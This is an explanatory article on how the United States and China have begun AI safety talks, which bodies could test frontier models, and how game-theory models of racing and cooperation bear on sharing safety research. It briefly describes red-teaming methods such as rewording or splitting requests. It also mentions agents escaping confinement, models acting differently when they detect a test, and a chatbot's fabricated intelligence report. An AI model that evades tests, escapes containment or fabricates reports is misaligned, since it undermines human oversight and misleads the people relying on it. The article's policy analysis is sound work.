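# How rival powers can test frontier AI models and share safety research while still competing

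## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and who would carry it out

Safety cooperation between AI rivals means testing models, comparing results, agreeing which dangers need research, exchanging safety practices, and warning each other when something goes wrong. The rivals do this while still competing to build the most capable systems. The United States and China are the main case because their companies make most of the strongest models. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a line for reporting AI incidents, but they have published only a few sentences about either.

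### What testers measure, and why a rival should care

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about biology and, once a developer connects it to tools, work through long tasks on a computer by itself. A model that does this last kind of work is called an agent. Developers train the model on very large amounts of data rather than programming each ability, and then find out what it has learned to do, mostly by testing it.

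A dangerous-capability test measures how far a model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful. To test for skill in cyberattack, a tester can build an isolated copy of a company's network, give the model the tools a human intruder would use, and record how far it gets. Testers use prompts, tools and repeated attempts to find the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. A low score can result from weak elicitation as well as from a weak model.

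In a safeguard test, or red teaming, the tester tries to get harmful help from a model with its protections in place, for instance by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. The two tests can give opposite results, since a model may be able to plan a serious attack but reliably refuse to, or may agree to everything but give useless advice. The capability test matters more for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, because anyone with a copy can train the refusals away.

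A failure in one country can hurt the other in several ways. Banks and hospitals in both countries run much of the same software, so a model that finds a security flaw in it endangers both. A pathogen made with the help of one country's model can spread to the other. Open-weight models are available everywhere from the day of release. An agent that escapes the system its developer confined it to may get into someone else's, possibly abroad.

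Both governments had reason to think about this in 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had alarmed both Beijing and Washington because it was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists among the year's incidents an attack by AI agents on the servers of Hugging Face, where developers share models.

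The same commentary retells a CNN report of 18 September about an incident that involved no attacker. In the spring, during the US conflict with Iran, an American military intelligence analyst studied a Chinese cargo ship using a chatbot, which produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he did not know of the matter. If the account is right, an ordinary chatbot error nearly led to an armed boarding. Huxiu infers from the dates that the story pushed the two governments into their September agreement. Neither government has made that connection, and officials were already discussing an emergency channel in May.

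### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

The idea of a channel is older than Mythos. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and authorised talks between their officials, who met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls.

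Former American officials disagree about why. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks that Chinese officials suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability, and that loss of control seemed remote to them because Chinese companies were concentrating on applications. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that Beijing lacked interest in the most advanced systems or was unaware of their risks. He thinks China trails because it lacks computing power, not by choice. Sullivan's account implies that Chinese officials first had to be persuaded that there was something to test for, while Remler's implies that they already knew and were bargaining.

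In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The principle covers only that decision, and the two leaders set no procedure for checking compliance. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" and says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found little interest.

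Mythos changed that. Shortly before President Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, a senior US official said the White House wanted a channel for discussing AI, though its form was "yet to be determined". The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that on 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would begin a dialogue.

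Washington and Beijing already differed in how they described the broader relationship that this dialogue would be part of. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, found that both governments presented the summit as a step toward stability, but Washington emphasized deals and Beijing emphasized a doctrine. The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), describes a relationship of "strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese version puts "respect" before those two terms. The addition is consistent with Beijing's complaint in Geneva that the United States combines safety proposals with measures to hold China back.

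Fudan University (2026) saw the May summit as moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. No date for the talks became public until Reuters reported on 21 July that the governments were planning them. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators interpreted the plan as a sign that Washington feared losing its advantage.

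### The September agreement

The first exchange took place during a trade negotiation. According to Huxiu, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met for eight hours on 20 September at JPMorgan's New York headquarters. Four days later, a Commerce Ministry spokesman in Beijing said the round had covered tariff cuts, new boards for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier truce. The spokesman added that Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the trade consultations, had held their first dialogue on AI under the consultation mechanism. The spokesman's remarks appear in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话；第八轮经贸磋商达成了多项共识*, a state television report republished by Wallstreetcn.

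Greer had said beforehand that export controls on chips, the issue over which the Geneva talks had failed, were not on the agenda. On 8 September, three US agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. The Chinese side responded to the accusation and still came to New York.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but can cooperate even more, and should not guard against each other, according to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Trump agreed that the countries should keep talking, according to the same report. At that meeting he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

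The two governments published the result in separate documents. The White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry released an eight-point list on 26 September, with AI as the seventh point. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the American terms as a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", a next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), an essay in a Chinese business publication, summarises the agreement in nearly the same terms, but uses "artificial intelligence" throughout and places the next round in November. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) also reports a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, but no major breakthrough.

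The documents have the same limited substance but use different names for the technology. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Two days after the Chinese list appeared, Guo was still speaking of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for a system far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. The published terms don't specify what kinds of incident the channel is for, so they wouldn't help an official decide whether a faulty chatbot report was an "SI incident".

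The governments also differ on how the talks fit into global AI governance. A reporter asked Guo whether a two-country mechanism, closer to the American model, meant that China had changed its position on global AI governance. He replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Beijing therefore treats the dialogue with Washington as an addition to a wider process.

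### What officials added in November

Neither September document, as reported, mentions testing. Bessent raised it on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to share what works best in "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and in keeping people in charge of the technology. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

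This is the most specific statement about testing in the public record, but it is only one side's expectation. Exchanging practices would also involve much less than exchanging results or access to models, since each side could describe its methods without sharing any scores. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) attributes the hope of exchanging norms for testing large models to Bessent, while the remarks it reports from Xie cover only cooperation in trade, technology and culture.

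Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports these remarks and his view that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

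This appears to go well beyond the 2024 nuclear understanding, since it would also cover conventional operations, but it is less well documented. No written statement released after the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the official Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's version mentions no limits on military systems.

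The sentence is also hard to apply. Bessent's wording could mean that a commander must confirm every strike, or only that a commander must approve the whole operation and can leave each strike to software. Neither government has explained which actions count as "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* also points out.

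Trump's own remarks were even less specific. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he announced "joint guardrails" at a White House press conference and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He did not define the guardrails. At the summit itself, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

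| Subject | Washington | Beijing | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue | Each side uses its own name |
| Purpose | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI | In writing on both sides |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 | In writing on both sides |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents | In writing, without a threshold |
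| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | No matching promise in the reported remarks | Speech of 10 November |
| Military AI | Humans in all "major military actions" | AI to remain "under human control" | No joint text; only Washington specifies military limits |
| Guardrails | "Joint guardrails", "moderate regulations" | Joint prevention of security risks | Trump's remarks, undefined |

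It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, set it for the 27th and said both sides were still working out the agenda and participants, partly online. No other outlet seems to have given that date. On 24 November Caixin still described the round as due that month, which suggests that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen did not count as one. By 4 December there was no public sign that the officials had met on the 27th, and no published result. They may have met quietly or postponed.

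### The bodies that could do the technical work

The announced terms do not assign the testing to anyone. Each country has institutions with relevant skills, but they are not exact counterparts.

The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. An AI safety institute, whatever its official name, is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and made it the industry's main government contact for testing commercial models. It works through voluntary agreements with developers, and its mandate includes unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

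CAISI's mandate also includes assessing the AI systems of adversaries. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and judged them less capable and less secure than American ones. CAISI therefore knows Chinese models well, but its duties include reporting on their weaknesses, so Chinese testers could reasonably ask who would see any findings they shared with it.

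China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network whose members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research academy under the industry ministry, and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chinese institutions presented it in Paris in February 2025 as their counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association gives foreigners a single point of contact, but the laboratories and staff belong to its members, and it has no regulatory power to make a company hand over a model.

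Among those members, Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to a frontier testing body. It has state backing, builds its own models and tests other people's. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework for frontier AI with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and connects Chinese and foreign researchers. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross, for dangers such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control. An American tester would recognise most of these dangers. Concordia AI can bring people together and explain each side's methods to the other, but it cannot commit the Chinese state to anything.

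The official rules come from a separate body, the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), which issued basic security requirements for generative AI services in 2024. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Most of these risks concern content, such as politically forbidden material, discrimination and breaches of other people's rights. This is mainly safeguard testing, as defined above, and a model could pass without anyone having measured how well it can break into networks. TC260's broader AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in 2025, covers weapons misuse and loss of human control, but only as guidance. A second committee, which the industry ministry set up in December 2024, writes technical standards for the AI industry.

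None of these bodies answers directly to the officials who lead the dialogue. Bessent runs the Treasury, while CAISI belongs to Commerce. Commerce also writes the chip export rules, and it tightened them again in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent has spoken of differences with Lutnick over those rules, although he later played them down. He Lifeng is responsible for the economy and trade, while China's cybersecurity and industry authorities oversee the standards committees. To exchange testing practices, each lead official would have to borrow specialists from another part of his government.

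No part of this structure is clearly responsible for the military understanding either. Defence officials meet separately. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another, on unsafe encounters at sea, met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Those groups would be a natural place to settle what human involvement means, but there is no public indication that anyone has asked them to.

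Trade officials are useful in the talks because they meet often and both presidents listen to them, but they also have trade deadlines to meet. The tariff truce runs out in January 2027. Within a week of the Shenzhen meeting, Beijing protested against reported new American tariffs, according to CNA's *China warns US against imposing new tariffs*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the same negotiators will have to divide their time between AI, the truce and a set of unfinished tariff cuts.

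## Deciding whether cooperation is worth the risk

Agreeing to talk does not commit either government to sharing anything. Before its specialists describe a test or disclose a weakness, each government has to weigh the risk that the information might help the other side build stronger models against the risk that, without it, the other side may release a model that does harm in both countries. Each government also has to decide how carefully to test its own country's models, since testing takes time and staff that developers could use to get ahead.

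Officials and researchers disagree about how these dangers compare. Some think cooperation helps the rival or is a trap. Others think narrow technical cooperation serves each side's own interest, and still others think the shared danger requires far more cooperation than either government has offered.

### Cooperation as a gift or a trap

Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they see AI as a winner-takes-all race that the United States must speed up to win. On that view, anything that slows American developers or improves Chinese ones could make the country lose. According to the newspaper, Washington also resents the terms it accepted when China joined the World Trade Organization and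 when the Obama administration negotiated with China on cybersecurity, because it now thinks they put American companies at a disadvantage.

Cooperation also carries a technical risk. Sheehan (2026), who supports cooperation, concedes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. A tester who knows which tools and prompts bring out a model's skill at breaking into networks has also learned something about how to build a model that does it better.

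Chinese officials have the opposite worry, that American safety proposals are the trap Jake Sullivan described. George Chen of the advisory firm The Asia Group told Lim and Kok (2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) that China sees American "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. Other countries share the suspicion. In September, Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

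A column in Jewish World Review argues that this suspicion is now a bigger obstacle than indifference. It reports that Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. If that reflects official thinking, Beijing already accepts that the risks are real but still needs convincing that safety is not a pretext for holding China back.

The main weakness of the case against cooperation is that harm from a rival's accident can cross the border. Withholding a testing method may protect a little of the American lead, but it also makes such an accident more likely. Sheehan gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the example shows that whether sharing is worth the risk depends on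 the technique. It also depends on whether the race has a single winner, in which case even a 2% gain might be decisive. Scott Kennedy, also of CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese believe there are many races. If they are right, a small gain in one would matter much less.

### Narrow cooperation out of self-interest

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the United States and China can reduce shared risks without broad trust or any compromise of national interests. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview by Hass and Chan, he points out that terrorists and criminals could use AI against either country. These attackers will choose whichever country's models have weaker protections, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". He proposes common but nonbinding guidelines for releasing frontier models, limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, and an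 emergency line.

Sheehan calls his version "AI safety in parallel". Each government reduces the risks from its own country's models because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks help both to do this better and let each see what the other is doing. He expects that without talks, leaders on each side would assume the other had given up on safety in order to win. He thinks American officials could tell from a detailed conversation, without having to believe Chinese promises, whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk. That is useful evidence, even though it doesn't guarantee action.

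Some Chinese scholars make a similar case. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the proposed incident channel requires both countries to admit they are vulnerable but does not require strategic trust. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, his colleague Xiao (2026) describes AI safety as one of the few areas where meaningful cooperation is still possible.

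The reasons American officials give at home for talking to China about AI can confirm what Chinese officials fear. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defended the dialogue as "self-preservation" because it shows Washington where China is going with AI. She also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Bessent said in May that he didn't think there would be talks on AI if China were leading. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he added that the United States would build its own practices and values into the guardrails and "roll those out to the world".

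A Chinese official could read these remarks as a plan to gather intelligence and write the rules while America is ahead. Chinese testers would still learn about American methods from the talks, but they would have reason to reveal little. Bessent also makes cooperation depend on the American lead. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Chan says Trump finds it easier to approve discussions because he is confident in that lead. If Chinese models caught up, American political support for the talks might disappear, even though the United States would have more reason to care how China tests its models, since an accident with one could do more damage.

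Narrow cooperation may also achieve too little. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that an incident channel would change little about the competition, because companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy says that Beijing asks for technical rather than politicised talks but has published no clear agenda, which leaves Washington to supply most of the topics.

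### The demand for much more

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western scientists have called for governments to agree on red lines that no AI system should cross. The China Focus student essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) counts such meetings as part of a network of research cooperation that grew while cooperation between the governments broke down.

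Some heads of American companies now also want more cooperation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council in September that countries should begin with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He said they should then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Roytburg also quotes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who told the same meeting that AI must be technology that "demonstrably remains under our control".

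If an AI system escaped human control and killed everyone, it would make no difference which country had won the race to build it. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, therefore sees a strong common interest in preventing this, and proposes joint risk assessment and coordination against malicious users.

AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* agrees that both countries want humanity to survive, but says their interests diverge over the outcomes between extinction and general prosperity, most of which leave one country richer or stronger than the other. A government will keep competing if it thinks extinction is unlikely and a military disadvantage is quite likely. The politics are also unpromising. Chan considers a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. VOA reports that Chris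 McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

Stricter controls could also favour some companies and hinder defenders. Roytburg notes that only a few rich companies could easily meet heavy testing and verification requirements. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models against the agents that attacked the company's systems in July. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead.

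Much of this disagreement is about how much a lead is worth, how bad an accident would be, and how much testing reduces the chance of one. Simple mathematical models show how the best choice changes with these quantities, though their values have to be estimated separately.

### How a race wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

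A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

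s = µ/(en).

Let µ be the importance of skill in the race, e the teams' enmity and n the number of teams. If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. It falls as µ rises, because differences in skill then decide more of the race and a team gains less by cutting precautions.

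Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Greatest enmity (e = 1) | Half that enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

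Less enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case, but the danger is greater when teams know their own or each other's capabilities than when they know neither. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer the next team is.

Sharing scores for dangerous capabilities can show who is ahead and by how much, and in the model, that knowledge can intensify a race. Descriptions of testing methods reveal less about who is ahead, and Bessent has said he expects to exchange methods. Sheehan's claim that openness calms a race concerns safety practices rather than capabilities. The model can't show whether he is right, because its teams already predict each other's precautions correctly. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

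In their model, speed also comes directly at the expense of safety, and the race has a finishing line and one winner. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI development may be a race without an end, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. They think the pressure to cut precautions can still arise in such a race, especially when the leaders are close together.

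### When it pays to cooperate

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI at the time, wrote about companies. By "cooperating" they mean maintaining an acceptable investment in safety while expecting others to do the same. Companies that cooperate in this sense can compete as hard as before on everything else.

They reduce the choice to four outcomes for each company: both cooperate, it alone cooperates, it alone defects, or both defect. A company should cooperate if doing so has the higher expected value, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. Five conditions make that more likely:

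- it trusts the other to cooperate;
- it would gain a lot if both cooperated;
- it would lose little if it cooperated alone;
- it would gain little by defecting alone;
- it would suffer badly if both defected.

An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions work together. Two rival countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to test a new model properly or skip the tests. If both make the same choice, each can expect a prize of 5 from its position in AI. If only one skips, it gets ahead and expects 7, while its rival expects 3. If there is an accident, each country loses an amount L, whoever caused it. The probability of an accident is 2% if both test, 12% if one skips and 18% if both skip.

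Subtracting the expected cost of an accident from the prize gives each country's payoff:

| This country's choice | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test | 5 − 0.02L | 3 − 0.12L |
| Skip | 7 − 0.12L | 5 − 0.18L |

If the rival tests, the country does better by testing when 5 − 0.02L is greater than 7 − 0.12L. Testing gives up 2 points of prize but lowers the chance of an accident from 12% to 2%, so it is better when 0.10L is greater than 2, or L is above 20. If the rival skips testing, the country still gives up 2 points of prize by testing but lowers the chance of an accident only from 18% to 12%, so testing is better when 0.06L is greater than 2, or L is above about 33.

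| Cost of an accident (L) | Both test | Skip while rival tests | Test while rival skips | Both skip | Best choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 | Skip, whatever the rival does |
| 25 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | Do the same as the rival |
| 40 | 4.2 | 2.2 | −1.8 | −2.2 | Test, whatever the rival does |

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when L is below 20. Each does better by skipping testing, whatever it expects the other to do, so both skip it. At L = 10, each gets 3.2, but each would get 4.8 if both tested.

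Between 20 and about 33, the two countries are in a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, so each joins only if the others will. Here each country wants to test if the other tests and to skip if the other skips. It is stable for both to test or for both to skip, but both countries prefer that they both test.

Above about 33, an accident is so costly that each country tests even if its rival doesn't.

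In the stag hunt, a country's decision depends on trust, as Askell and colleagues define it. Testing is the better choice when p, the probability it assigns to its rival testing, is greater than 50/L − 1.5. This threshold is 50% at L = 25 and about 17% at L = 30.

Researchers disagree about which of these games resembles the real contest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, because rival states value being ahead more than being safe. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describe a trust dilemma, in which a state ranks mutual restraint first, racing alone second, a race by both third and restraint alone last. The example has the same order at L = 25. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing language models, matches the prisoner's dilemma to capability races and the stag hunt to the adoption of safe practices.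 The same two countries could be in both games at once, which would support the case for narrow cooperation, because they could coordinate on testing while still racing on capability.

Mutual carelessness can be a mistake even when an accident hurts only the side that causes it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players choose a safe or an unsafe step each round, and an unsafe step risks only the player's own winnings. The unsafe step always earns more points in that round. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding an accident, so they do worse once the accumulated risk passes about 13%.

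### What negotiators could change

In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help, because a country that was certain its rival would test would still skip its own tests. Negotiators would have to reduce the advantage of skipping, or give each side something to lose in later rounds. *The Manhattan Trap* expresses doubt that promises between states can do this when leaders believe their country's survival is at stake.

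In the stag hunt, reassurance can be enough to get both governments to test. Each needs evidence that the other is testing and knows how to test, and the technical conversations that Sheehan recommends could provide some of it. If an accident would be even more damaging, both governments test without an agreement. Talks would then mainly help each side test better, which is close to Sheehan's idea of safety in parallel.

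Governments act on their own estimates of L, the loss from an accident, and those estimates may differ. Suppose Washington puts L at 25 and Beijing puts it at 10. Beijing will skip testing whether or not Washington tests. If Washington expects that, it will skip testing too, although it would have tested alongside a careful rival. A demonstration that convinced Beijing the danger was greater could do more to get both sides testing than a promise from either. Such a demonstration might work if Sullivan's account of the Geneva talks is right, but if Daniel Remler's is right, Chinese officials would learn little from it.

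### What the example leaves out

The example counts only what each country gains for itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* adds rivalry by subtracting ψ times the opponent's capability from a state's own, where ψ is how much the state minds the opponent's capability. Subtracting the rival's prize in the same way multiplies both thresholds in the example by 1 + ψ. If each country minds its rival's prize as much as it values its own, ψ is 1 and the thresholds double, to 40 and about 67. An accident that was previously bad enough to make both countries test can now leave them in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The "zero sum" thinking that Chen describes would therefore make cooperation harder even if everyone agreed about the danger.

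The example also assumes that tests work. Suppose they were so poor that an accident still had a 10% probability when both countries tested, with the other probabilities unchanged. If its rival tested, a country would then benefit from testing too only if L were above 100. If L were between about 33 and 100, each country would want to test only if the other didn't, and each would hope that the other did the work. Better tests can therefore change countries' incentives to test as well as the risk of an accident.

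Real countries are not equally advanced, and an accident might hurt one much more than the other. They can also test more or less thoroughly. Askell and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in their analysis, noting that a company may neglect safety without meaning to and that others may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement. In both the United States and China, companies do much of the testing. Regulators and courts can penalize a company for carelessness, but no authority has comparable power over the two governments.

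Finally, the example leaves out the decision to share what a country knows about testing. Sharing could make an accident less likely but also help the rival catch up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that explaining a method to the rival lowers the probability of an accident by one percentage point but makes the sharing country lose 0.2 of its prize. Sharing is then worthwhile if L is above 20. If the country lost 0.5 of its prize instead, L would have to be above 50. A government could reasonably share one method and keep another secret, even if its trust in the rival stayed the same.

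## Choosing which safety research to share

Officials who want to share one method and withhold another need a way to sort them. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Each side lists the dangers and research problems that worry it.
2. The two sides compare their lists and find the items they have in common.
3. Specialists screen each common item for what a rival could gain from it.
4. The two sides choose how to work on the items that pass: by publishing openly, by running parallel projects or by running a joint one.

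Suggestions for the lists already exist. At a Brookings Institution discussion on 6 October 2026, Matt Sheehan proposed technical exchanges on testing for loss of human control, testing models that may behave differently when they detect a test, and building sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to contain a model. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thought standards and guidelines were a more realistic subject than arms control, partly because the two countries perceive the risks differently. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports both views.

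### Comparing the two lists

Researchers can compare the two countries' concerns before either government writes a list. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They included regulations, technical standards, draft laws, company white papers and developers' reports on their own models. The researchers read each document in its original language and marked every passage that dealt with a risk or a way of governing AI from a fixed set of categories, 430 passages in all.

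They then graded how far the two countries agreed in each category. Overlap was "strong" if most of the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" if the two sides mostly understood or emphasised the matter differently. Two of the researchers graded each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
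|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, researchers and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

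The United States and China can agree on a risk category and still disagree about what to test. Both countries' documents mention chemical and biological dangers. The American ones focus on how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do with the internet. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, put hazardous chemicals under "content security" in its safety benchmark, beside gambling and pornography. An American tester would therefore measure whether the model helps someone make a weapon, while a Chinese tester would check whether it produces forbidden text. Negotiators would have to compare the tests as well as the categories to find a real overlap.

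The study also partly compares American officials with Chinese companies, because federal agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, while companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese ones. It relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Chinese policy has changed too. A 2024 draft of a TC260 standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons and a later draft dropped it, but the committee's 2025 framework covers weapons misuse. The study is still a good source of questions to ask each government, but it is now a poor guide to their current positions.

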